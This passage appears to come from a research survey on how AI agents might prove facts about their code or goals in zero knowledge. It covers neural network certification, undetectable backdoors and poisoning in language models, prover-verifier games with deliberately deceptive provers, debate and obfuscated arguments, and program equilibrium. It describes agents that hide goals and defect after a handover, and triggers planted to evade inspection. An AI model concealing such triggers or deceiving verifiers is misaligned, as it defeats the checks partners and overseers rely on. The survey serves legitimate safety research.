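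The prover also has to show that no line falls below its neuron's output anywhere in the neuron's input range. For ReLU, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the graph of ReLU bends only upwards and so can't rise above a straight line that meets it at both ends. In the example, the prover shows that z/2 + 1 equals ReLU(z) at z = −2 and z = 2. For networks that use smooth, S-shaped functions instead of ReLU, PANDA checks four points. CROWN may take a long time to find a good line, but the proof doesn't have to repeat the search.

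Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The claim to be proved was that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. For a ReLU network with 2.9 million weights, a 17-megabyte proof took 226 seconds to make and about 10 seconds to check. Running CROWN without the cryptography took 0.44 seconds, so making the proof took about 500 times as long.

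PANDA's prototype uses component proofs that are not zero-knowledge. Its developers estimate that zero-knowledge versions would multiply the proving time by only a small constant. PANDA also certifies a rounded copy of the network, and they measured the effect of rounding but did not prove a limit on it. The partner must publicly state which region it wants certified, which may reveal what it fears. A related system, SecureCROWN, hides the region from the network's owner but assumes that the owner follows the protocol.

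*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) proves a claim that might suit a worried partner better. It lets a bank show a customer that its decision on a loan didn't depend on, say, the customer's gender. The certificate gives a distance ε, and the bank's network makes the same decision about everyone whose other details are within ε of the customer's, whatever their gender. An agent could replace gender with an input for whether its partner can retaliate, and prove that its decision to cooperate doesn't depend on that input. The proof would then cover the handover. But other inputs might also reveal that the partner was helpless, and the proof would have to show that the decision doesn't depend on any of those either.

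FairProof relies on how a ReLU network divides its inputs into flat-sided pieces and applies a single linear formula inside each one. The prover starts in the piece that contains the customer's data and explores outwards, crossing the nearest unexplored wall each time, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. It uses the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall, which is easier to prove than the distance to the wall itself and is never greater. It repeats the search for each value of the sensitive detail and reports the smallest distance. The proof shows that every piece comes from the committed weights and that the prover crossed the walls in the right order.

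The networks in Yadav and colleagues' experiments had only six to ten hidden neurons. For one set of loan data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes long. The certificate also reveals how many walls the prover explored. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and FairProof couldn't run when Zhong and colleagues tried it on their smallest digit network. PANDA took 35 seconds on a network from FairProof's tests, about half as long as FairProof.

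*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025), an honours thesis at Emory University, starts from FairProof but replaces the exact search with sampling. The system uses verifiable randomness so that the prover can't choose easy inputs, and it proves the network's calculations in zero knowledge. In experiments on artificial networks, it told fair models from unfair ones, and checking a proof took constant time. But the result is an estimate, because sampling can miss a small pocket of bad inputs.

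*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. The proof gives an overall bound based on summary quantities, such as how far a weight matrix can stretch its input. Zhong and colleagues consider such global guarantees weaker than certificates for particular regions.

### How large a network, and how large a region

Larger networks are hard to certify even without secrecy, when the verifier can read all the weights. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition had 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any entrant could answer every question about it. An entrant scores 10 points for a correct answer,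 zero for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer.

Language models are transformers, which are especially hard to verify. The competition's transformer problems used image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The team that proposed these problems, which also won the competition, had reduced the number of layers and attention heads. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times as large as the largest of these classifiers.

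The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. For the network with 138 million weights, some of the problems allowed only a single pixel to change. A certificate that lets every pixel in a 784-pixel image vary by 1% of its range in either direction still covers only about one in 10¹³³² of all possible images. Most images outside that region look like noise, but a trigger might look like noise too.

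When the input is text, a certificate can also fail to show which sentences it covers. One set of problems in the competition used small networks that classify sentences after another program has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. A certificate for these networks covers a region of those numbers, and a rephrased threat or request could easily fall outside it.

If a network has very few inputs, a certificate can sometimes cover its whole input range, as in the two-neuron example. Several networks in the competition have between two and six inputs, including a network with 13,000 weights that detects aircraft collisions. An agent could pass every decision to attack through a small network and prove that the network never approves an attack while a treaty is in force. But a much larger network would probably have to determine whether a treaty was in force, and the certificate wouldn't cover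 mistakes or deliberate falsehoods in its output.

### Explanations as short proofs

A universal claim, such as that a program never defects, can take little computation to prove if there is a short explanation of why it is true. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such explanations in trained networks by working out which parts perform which steps. Gross and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

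*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher writes a verifier program V(θ, E), where θ is the network's weights and E is the explanation. V returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation lets V return a higher bound with less computation, while a wrong one leads to a poor bound, so the method also tests the explanation. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have developed it further.

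Gross and colleagues studied small one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Without an explanation of how the network works, the surest way to measure its accuracy is to run it on every input, which means about 17 million inputs for, say, four numbers between 1 and 64. An explanation of how the network compares numbers lets V handle many inputs at once. The researchers found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs.

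An agent could keep both θ and E secret and prove in zero knowledge that V, run on its committed weights, returned a certain accuracy figure. This would improve on random testing because it leaves no sampling error. But a guarantee of accuracy still allows some failures. To exclude even one bad input among 17 million, the figure would have to be above 99.999994%.

The proofs are also far from covering a network that could negotiate. The transformers lacked components that language models normally have, and even so, Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the proof for one part of them. They found that the main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, so V has to assume the worst about the rest, and these worst cases add up. They suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about typical cases,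 but an agent worried about a deliberate trigger would then lose the main advantage of a proof over testing.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Explanations might not reveal a carefully hidden trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

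One version of the theorem applies to any classifier. Someone who can run the altered classifier but not look inside it cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the planted behaviour. In another version, the planted behaviour stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this stronger version only for certain training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and it may not extend to language models.

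An agent that disclosed all its code might therefore still fail to reassure a careful partner. Even an honest agent could be wrong about its own behavior, because its makers may have planted a trigger that it can't find.

The stronger version also limits region certificates. Suppose an efficient program could use the weights of honestly trained networks to certify that small changes to an input never change the output. It could not certify the altered networks, for which this claim is false, so anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which contradicts the theorem. For these training methods, the program must therefore fail on almost all honest networks too. If a prover does produce a valid certificate, it still proves that the region contains no trigger, whoever trained the network.

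This argument assumes that the certifier can examine only the network. An honest agent can offer more evidence, either about its design or about its training. For example, its design could include a filter like the one discussed earlier, which checks every output regardless of any triggers in the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input before the network receives it, which can disrupt triggers that depend on small, precise changes. An agent could prove that its committed code adds the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it.

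*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method relies on the correct answers following a pattern, such as f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) modulo a prime. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Each question on its own is completely random, so whoever chose x can't use it to trigger the backdoor. This could protect routine calculations about how to divide resources, but a decision about whether to keep a promise is unlikely to follow such a pattern.

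Evidence about training would have to cover where the random numbers came from. In the stronger version of the theorem, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Showing these numbers to the verifier afterwards doesn't reveal the tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues mention three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

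Two agents building a successor could do this themselves. One commits to a number, the other announces a number, the first opens its commitment, and they use the sum modulo a prime. If both finish the exchange, neither can control the result. An existing agent can't repeat its training this way, so its makers would need to have recorded random numbers from a source they couldn't influence. Even if proving a complete record became practical, the proof would show only that the makers followed the recipe they chose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the problem is considerably harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as an agent's makers normally do.

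It would also be useful to prove that an attacker could influence training only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger rule this way. A training procedure that can plant the rule through labels is a method for learning the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If no efficient method can learn a rule, the attacker can't plant it through labels.

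Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard. So if an agent could prove that its makers had influenced its training only through labels, that proof would rule out triggers that cannot be recovered even with enough examples. But the defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger at work, and a partner might not see one until the agent betrays it.

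## Can AI systems learn to prove and check claims that have no formal statement?

A defender can recover a trigger rule from labelled examples without anyone writing the rule down first. A similar approach might work for claims like "I mean you no harm", which nobody can yet specify formally. A partner would collect examples of true and false claims, then train a neural network to generate questions for whoever makes such a claim and use the answers to classify it as true or false.

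### Training a verifier against a liar

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game between two networks. The verifier is trustworthy but weak, and has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input x. The prover is more powerful, sees the same input and sends the verifier a message z. If y is the correct answer, the networks learn to minimise these losses:

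verifier's loss = −log P(verifier answers y, given x and z),

prover's loss = −log P(verifier answers "yes", given x and z).

The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to deceive the verifier when the correct answer is no.

One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The protocol still worked when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to convince it. Verifiers that had been trained only with helpful provers were easy to deceive.

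The outcome depends on the order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies. If the prover must choose first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would exploit any that did. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, since neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play and found that only two guarantee a good result. In both, the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before seeing the particular input.

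In Anil and colleagues' prover-verifier games, the prover sends a single message and the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this limits Anil and colleagues' guarantee to claims in NP, because the guarantee requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim. "My policy never defects" may not be provable this way, because it may have no short proof that the verifier can check.

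The guarantee also fails if the verifier can make occasional mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day give an example in which one true claim comes up much more often than any other. The verifier can lower its average loss by accepting nearly everything, since it then gets the common claim right.

### Learning which questions to ask

Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds, and it scores both networks on their worst cases. Let e₁ be the highest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects the claim. Let e₀ be the highest probability, over all false claims, that it accepts. The losses are

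verifier's loss = e₁ + e₀,

prover's loss = e₁ − e₀.

Let e₁ be the probability that a verifier rejects a true claim, and e₀ the probability that it accepts a false one. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system *valid* if e₁ + e₀ is below 1 whatever prover the verifier faces on false claims. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts every claim with probability q does not meet this condition, because e₁ = 1 − q and e₀ = q add up to 1.

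Their main theorem concerns *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. If a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier moving first. The prover lowers its loss by raising e₀, so a verifier that moves first has to prepare for a prover that argues very persuasively for false claims. A similar theorem covers two provers that can't communicate with each other.

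"Valid" is a weak requirement, since a verifier with error rates e₁ = e₀ = 0.45 meets it. A majority vote over 1,000 independent conversations would reduce that verifier's error rate to less than 1 in 1,000. But repetition only helps if the mistakes are due to chance in individual conversations. If the verifier misunderstands a false claim, it may accept it all 1,000 times. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier theory of this kind, by Zhang and Sedoc, assumed both an idealised verifier and independent rounds.

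The theorem defines the goal, but reaching it is hard because the verifier learns from a finite set of labelled examples, while e₁ and e₀ depend on every possible claim. Good average results on the examples imply good worst-case results only if the problem is regular enough, for instance if similar claims always lead to similar error rates. A password backdoor breaks this condition, because a backdoored program may differ from a safe one in only a few places.

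A third network can instead search for the claims on which the verifier does worst. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, this adversary picks one true and one false claim, so someone still has to know which claims are true.

### Adding a spy and a forger

The protocol so far does nothing to protect the prover's secrets. To make it zero-knowledge, Hammond and Adam-Day add two more networks. One is a dishonest verifier that tries to extract information from the prover. The other is a simulator that knows whether the claim is true and tries to forge the conversation without talking to the prover. They measure what leaks by

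leakage = max over x of ½ Σ |P(conversation m really happens) − P(simulator writes m)|,

where the sum runs over all possible conversations m. A leakage of 0 means that the forgeries and the real conversations have the same distribution. With a leakage of 0.02, an observer with unlimited computing power who sees one conversation, equally likely to be real or forged, can tell which it is at most 51% of the time.

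The dishonest verifier tries to increase the leakage, while the simulator and the prover try to reduce it. The prover must prioritize convincing the honest verifier, because otherwise it could eliminate leakage by always sending the same message. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the problem has a valid zero-knowledge proof system, a suitable equilibrium of this larger game is such a system.

In practice, this is much weaker than cryptographic zero knowledge, which holds against every efficient verifier. Training produces only one dishonest verifier, and if it is bad at extracting secrets, the measured leakage will be low even though a better one could learn a lot.

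### Small graphs and buggy programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested their protocols on 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier had to determine whether the two graphs were *isomorphic*, meaning that one is the other with its points renamed. They gave the verifier a network too small to solve the problem reliably alone, but the verifier could pick a random point in one graph, query the prover for the matching point in the other, and check whether the two points looked alike.

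Verifiers learned to classify isomorphic pairs almost perfectly with the question-and-answer protocol. The single-message protocol brought no improvement, since it doesn't let the verifier ask for a point. Neither did debate or the two-prover version, probably because this strategy is harder to learn with more than one prover. Even on this toy problem, accuracy jumped only with about 10,000 training examples.

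They also tried the zero-knowledge version on the graphs, but not on anything more complicated. Leakage tended to fall as they gave it more weight in the prover's loss, though the relationship was rough.

In the second experiment, which used natural language, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program did what a written description asked. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with correct human solutions and used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to insert a subtle bug into a copy of each solution. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o, a more capable model, played the provers, and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had succeeded.

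The two best protocols, one where the verifier questions a single prover and one where it questions two, raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time, since repetition can't fix those errors. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover protocol did best.

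The gain depended partly on the training method. The lone verifier had learned to reject too often. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the correct labels during training, its average accuracy rose a lot, while that of the interactive protocols changed little. The 11% gain therefore probably overstates how much questioning adds to a well-trained verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the current form of the method as a guarantee of safety. Their theorems cover exact equilibria or approximate ones with a known tolerance, and nobody can confirm that a trained pair of networks has reached either. They also point out that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. An agent trained this way to prove its honesty would therefore also become better at deceiving.

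### Which liars the verifier has met

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models on Anil and colleagues' game with a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one that argues for wrong answers. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. However, their definition of a sound verifier covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models. That is reasonable for a company checking its own models, but if two agents from different makers checked each other, each agent's verifier would face a prover unlike any it had been trained against.

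An agent might also be reluctant to retrain itself just to become easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the model that finds the answer, the solver, fixed. A second model, the translator, turns the solver's convoluted solution into a form the verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. An agent could leave its own network unchanged and train a translator to put its arguments in checkable form. However, the method needs a dataset of problems with correct answers, and when the claim is about an agent's goals, the partner doesn't know the correct answer.

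### Models that prove each answer

A learned verifier can have weaknesses that nobody has found. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier V as an ordinary algorithm and proves that it is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability s. This guarantee applies to each answer separately, so a customer doesn't need to know how often the model is right. If the answer they receive is wrong, V will almost certainly reject it.

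The model's ability to produce convincing proofs is measured only on average. A model is *β-self-proving* if V accepts its answer with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Its answer is then correct with probability at least β − s. The remaining failures are safe because the model can't convince V, and the customer has to try again or find a better model.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For example, a prover can show that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6 by pointing out that

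3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

A prover can show that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6 by giving the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side, so it can't be greater than 6. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. A prover that falsely claims the answer is 3 can't find such an equation, because adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

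The paper proposes two training methods. The model can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can attempt proofs and learn from whether the verifier V accepts them. Developers now widely use a variant of the second method to train large language models on tasks with checkable answers.

To apply self-proving models to the claim "this agent's goal is G", someone would have to write a verifier V and prove that it rejects every false claim about an agent's goal. That proof requires a formal specification of the claim, which the partner was trying to do without. Self-proving models are more useful for claims that already have a formal specification. An agent could train itself to find formal proofs about its own code, and its partner could check each proof regardless of how often the agent fails to find one.

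### Debate between two provers

A person can also judge claims that have no specification. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to attack. The debate continues until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to settle.

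For instance, one system writes a large program and the other claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a library, and their disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

Irving and his co-authors proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs. Debate still works if some steps consist of asking a person, but the single-prover method behind Shamir's theorem doesn't. That method turns the whole computation into algebra, as with the treaty program in the sum-check example, and nobody can do this with human judgement.

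The original theorem allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for debaters with limited computing power. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of questions put to the human stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, a person checking a long legal contract might read only a few sentences. The results also cover judges whose answers are partly random.

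In exchange, a debater has to write out its whole argument in a form that a human could judge, even though the human will read only a small part. An argument about an agent's goals would probably describe much of the agent's code, and the opponent would have to see that description, so debate is not zero-knowledge.

Debate also needs a suitable opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able debaters, at least one of them honest. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the better strategy, but acknowledged that this might not hold. If an agent makes a claim about itself, the most capable critic might be a copy of the agent, but the copy would have the same reasons to lie. The partner has a strong reason to expose a lie but doesn't know the code.

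Tests of debate with language models have been moderately encouraging. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser, but only slightly better than alone. Arnesen and colleagues found the same year that training the debaters improved the judges' accuracy, while training a single adviser did not. In 2025, Lang and colleagues used ideas from debate to help a weak model supervise a stronger one.

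Hammond and Adam-Day found that their verifiers often rejected correct programs after a debate. They suggest that the critic had the easier job because it only had to argue that one line contained a bug, while the defender had to argue that every line was correct. An agent that claims it would never betray its partner would be in the defender's position.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

A liar can exploit this kind of debate by making its argument impossible to check. Suppose an agent claims that it would never attack, and supports this by claiming separately that each of the 1,000 components of its code is harmless. The opponent knows that at least one component is harmful, but each is too complicated to analyse. If only one is harmful and the opponent has to guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. The liar may not know which component is harmful either.

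In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a debater makes a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone planning them. Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the full argument, but then they can no longer concentrate on the few points in dispute.

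*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. The opponent, Bob, only estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

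In the example, Bob can give each component a 99.9% probability of being harmless. This is consistent with his view that the agent is dangerous, because it implies that one component in 1,000 is harmful on average. Alice can beat him only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the fault is.

However, Bob could give the same estimates if all 1,000 components were harmless. Alice would then have to show that 99.9% should have been 100%, a difference too small to demonstrate. The protocol therefore rejects arguments whose conclusion depends on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments without this weakness *stable*.

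Suppose instead that the agent has 1,000 safeguards, any 500 of which would be enough to stop an attack, and that 990 work. This argument is stable because Bob would have to set hundreds of his estimates far too low to make the agent look dangerous, and Alice could easily challenge one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument made of solvable steps can beat any Bob. An honest Bob beats a dishonest Alice on average, even if her argument is obfuscated, but he needs computing power comparable to hers. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

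Both guarantees matter for claims about objectives. "My policy never defects" fails if a single part of the argument is false, so an honest agent may have no stable argument for it unless the agent's design has a lot of redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also construct the honest Bob by fixing Alice's strategy and then playing her against herself many times. To do the same, a partner would need something like unlimited practice debates with the agent, which the agent might well refuse.

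### One prover and a judge

Chen and colleagues ask when a human judge can check a claim with one prover and no opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that this is impossible for some computations. If a conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable judgements, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider conclusions that stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. They argue that this requirement is natural because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on a few answers has little value.

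Suppose an agent claims that a judge would approve of its conduct in at least 90% of 10,000 situations, when the true figure is 85%. To support the claim, the agent has to misreport at least 500 of the judge's answers. If the verifier asks the judge about 60 of the situations, chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of catching a false answer. If the agent instead claims approval in all 10,000 situations and the true number is 9,999, it has to misreport only one answer, and 60 checks would almost certainly miss it.

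Most of the difficulty in Chen and colleagues' protocols comes from questions that depend on earlier answers. A dishonest prover could wait to see which answers the verifier wants to check and adjust the others to fit. To prevent this, the prover first sends a short checksum of all the questions and answers, then proves that what it reveals later matches the checksum.

The partner could act as the judge, so the two agents would not need an authority they both trust. It would see only the situations it checked, but it could still learn how the agent behaves in each of them. It would also be judging the agent's conduct, which is compatible with many different goals.

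### Where would the labels come from?

Training a verifier for the claim "this agent's goal is G" requires examples that each include an agent whose real goal is known.

The labels would be exact if the partner wrote programs with an explicit utility function and a public planner, as in the modular design described earlier. But an agent with this design can prove cryptographically what its utility function is, so it doesn't need a learned verifier. A verifier trained on such programs may also not be useful for checking a large neural network.

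For neural networks, the partner could use the reward function from training as the label. But Brown and Young's maze experiments showed that this function doesn't determine what an agent will prefer, so a verifier trained on such labels might learn to recognise how an agent was trained rather than what its objectives are.

Labels based on conduct have a different fault. An agent like the taker, which cooperates only until the handover, would get the same label as an honest agent until it was too late. The partner could choose a goal and train some agents to hide it, but the verifier would then learn to detect agents that hide their goals in the same way.

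Collecting more examples solves only part of the problem because, as with random tests of a policy, good results apply only to cases drawn in the same way as the examples. An agent that knows about the verifier, and may have practised against a copy of it, isn't a randomly drawn case.

Even perfect labels wouldn't help a verifier that sees only conversation. Suppose an honest agent and a taker both claim to be honest, and the taker can give every answer that the honest agent would. The verifier then accepts both with the same probability q. It wrongly rejects the honest agent with probability 1 − q and wrongly accepts the taker with probability q, so its two error probabilities add up to at least 1. No valid proof system exists in this case, so Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem can't yield one.

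Questioning can work only if an honest agent can do something that a dishonest one can't. In the graph experiment, a prover could find a matching point only if there was one. In the blue-plus task, the verifier could look at the image directly. To check an agent's goals, a verifier would need similar access to the agent's weights, or at least to cryptographic proofs about them, and the prover would help it interpret what it found. For example, a prover might point out the part of the network that scores outcomes. The verifier would again have to learn from labelled examples whether that part represents the agent's goal.

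A learned verifier may be more useful for checking a successor that the agents build together. Their agreement might be in ordinary language, and each agent would need to check that the successor's code carries it out. This check is similar to Hammond and Adam-Day's programming task. Each agent could write thousands of small agreements and matching programs, insert bugs into some of the programs, and train its own verifier on them without knowing the other agent's goals. But a small model inserted the bugs in Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment, and the other agent might be far better at hiding one.

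## How does proving without disclosing change bargaining between agents?

A proof helps an agent in a negotiation only if it changes what the partner does. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied a simpler case in which each side shows the other its whole program.

### Programs that read each other

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so without binding promises both defect and get 1 each.

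In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that chooses for them and can read the other player's program. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1.

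Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises. If a way of playing the game, including one with random choices, gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, then some pair of programs makes that way of playing an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1.

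In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the equilibria in this proof "very brittle". If one programmer adds a comment to the code, or writes it in Python instead of C++, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Agents from different makers would almost never have identical code.

### Cooperating because of a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced matching with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

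FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program is searching for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither seems able to go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in this case. Without a hint, all of them got it wrong at first.

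The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate". (Logicians have a standard way of writing sentences that refer to themselves.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then "S is provable" is provable too, because anyone can check the proof of S step by step.
3. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
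4. Both programs find that proof, so they cooperate.

These steps show that if S is provable, both programs cooperate. S is that conditional statement, so the steps prove S. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

The default action matters a lot. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, then by the same argument two copies of it will both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier.

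FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

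A real program can't search through proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length. If two programs each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will, they cooperate with each other once their length limits are large enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the original argument to any payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Neither result makes the search fast, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

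*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids the search. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of them cooperates outright. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 100 levels on average. But a program that always defects can exploit it 1% of the time.

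### Proving one property instead of showing the code

All these programs need to read or run their opponent's code. This requirement creates the dangers described in the first section, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that it may also be impractical and that agents may implement their promises in incompatible ways.

One proposal from the forum debate uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Agent A sends its encrypted code to agent B. B runs a test on the encrypted code that outputs 1 for "trustworthy" or 0 for "not trustworthy", along with B's digital signature. The output is still encrypted, so B returns it to A. A decrypts it, checks that the result is only a 0 or a 1, and sends the decrypted output back to B. B knows the result is genuine because A can't forge the signature.

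The flaw is that A can't see which test B ran. B could test whether A would pay a ransom of £500,000, then repeat the protocol with different amounts to find A's limit among a million possibilities in 20 runs. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because both sides know which claim A is proving.

The agents still need a claim that leads to cooperation. "I will cooperate with you" is hard to prove if the decision depends on the partner's hidden code. If each agent waits for the other to prove this first, neither can start, and neither can search for a proof about code it hasn't seen. A conditional promise of the kind described earlier works better. Let P be this property of a program:

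it cooperates with any program that comes with a valid proof of P.

The definition of P can refer to P itself because a program can contain a description of its own proof checker. An agent can prove P before meeting a partner, since P is a claim about how the agent's code responds to every possible proof. When two agents exchange proofs of P, each has satisfied the other's condition, so both cooperate.

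A defector has to get a false proof accepted. If it succeeds with probability s and gets 1 when it fails, defecting is worth

3s + 1·(1 − s) = 1 + 2s

on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Honesty therefore pays as long as s is below ½. The proofs in earlier sections have error rates far below this, provided the prover can't break their assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the code in the commitment is the code that acts.

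Many of Tennenholtz's equilibria should still hold after this change. In these equilibria, a program does its agreed part if its partner's program will do the same, and otherwise punishes the partner. It can do this without seeing the partner's code, by punishing whenever the proof is missing. Programs that respond to finer details need more proofs. For example, PrudentBot would have to ask for a separate proof that its partner isn't an unconditional cooperator. An unconditional cooperator couldn't supply that proof, and its failure to do so would reveal its weakness.

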